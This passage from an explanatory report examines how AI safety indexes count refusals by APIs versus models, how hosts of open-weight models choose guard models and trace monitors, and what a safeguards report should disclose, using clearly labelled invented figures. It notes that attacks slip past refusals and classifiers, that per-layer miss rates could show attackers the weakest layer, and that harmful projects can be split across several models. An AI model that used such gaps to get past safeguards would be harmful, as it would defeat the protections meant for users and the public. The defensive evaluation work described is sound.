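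The index tests commercial models through their makers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate a motivated attacker who could download a model and leave the filters out. That is a reasonable choice, but a ranking of both kinds compares complete products with bare models. An open model's low score doesn't show how safe it is on a host with good filters.

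Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two products each stop 95 of 100 harmful requests:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the API | 90 | 10 |
| Refused by the model | 5 of the remaining 10 | 85 of the remaining 90 |
| Answered | 5 | 5 |

The products have the same refusal rate, but only the model could refuse requests from a vetted customer exempt from the filter. Product B's model refused 94% of the requests it received, while product A's refused half. This comparison may be unfair to A, because the ten requests that got past its filter were probably the best disguised. The company would have to run the other 90 with the filter off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, to find out how A's model would handle them.

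### Open-weight models and their hosts

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers has to supply the safety stack itself, and it can't count on the model to make up for missing safeguards. Whitehead (2026) reported on December 2, in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that open-weight models had done worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

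Hosts have some advantages over businesses that buy access to a closed model. They can read the full reasoning trace and the activations, so they can use trace monitors and train their own probes. They can also choose among guard models with public weights, such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard.

The choice involves accuracy, cost and delay. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026) compares Red Hat's guardrails on all three with decision models, which are built to choose an answer rather than write one. In its November Decision Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that decision models cost from $14 to $859 per million tasks. If each safety check cost as much as one of those tasks, checking 10 million exchanges would cost between $140 and $8,590. The most expensive model cost about eight times as much as the top-scoring one, which cost $102 per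 million tasks, but did not score higher. Delays also vary widely, especially between guard models that write out their reasoning and those that don't.

The Decision Index mostly measures other work, such as extracting facts from invoices and research papers. Artificial Analysis removed WildGuardTest, its test of safety judgements, because so many models scored near the top. A host therefore needs to test candidates on its own traffic, including difficult harmless requests. It should also check whether rewording a question changes the verdict, which the index tests with 120 questions.

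When a host's filter blocks a prompt, the result doesn't measure the safety of the model behind it. The cloud company Ubicloud excludes such prompts from its safety scores for open models and reports them separately. This keeps the filter from raising the model's score, although the remaining prompts may not be typical of the original test. For a customer, the more useful figure is how often harmful content gets past the host's whole system. Even that figure can miss harm, because someone can spread a harmful project over several models that each look safe when tested alone.

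### What a safeguards report should state

Labels on public benchmarks have long been too brief to describe a product. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, an earlier set of safety grades, lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as "API, with option". Readers can tell from this label that there was a special setting, but not which safeguards were on.

A useful report would give the details in the right-hand column below. The figures are invented.

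| Item | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model X | Model X with the August 7 biology classifier, tested August 20–24 |
| Active layers | Safeguards on | Standard system prompt, trained refusals and exchange classifier on; account review off; no exemptions |
| Who answered | 80% of tasks passed | Main model completed 900 of 1,000 tasks and passed 740; fallback completed 80 and passed 60; 20 had no answer |
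| False positives | 85% fewer than before | 40 of 100,000 ordinary requests; 12 of 400 harmless requests from working biologists |
| Misses | Blocks 99% of attacks | Of 500 attacks, 45 got past the model's refusals alone, 31 past the classifier alone, and 6 past both together |

Readers can use the last row to check whether the two layers share weaknesses. If the layers failed independently, about three of the 500 attacks would get past both (500 × 0.09 × 0.062 ≈ 2.8). Six is about twice that, but with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. The report should also state how many attempts each attacker had and whether they could learn from a block.

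Companies have a good reason not to publish everything, since a list of layers with their miss rates could help an attacker find the weakest one. FAR.AI dealt with a similar problem by publishing a redacted report and offering the full version to governments, developers and established security researchers. A company could similarly publish the combined miss rate and give independent testers the rates for each layer.
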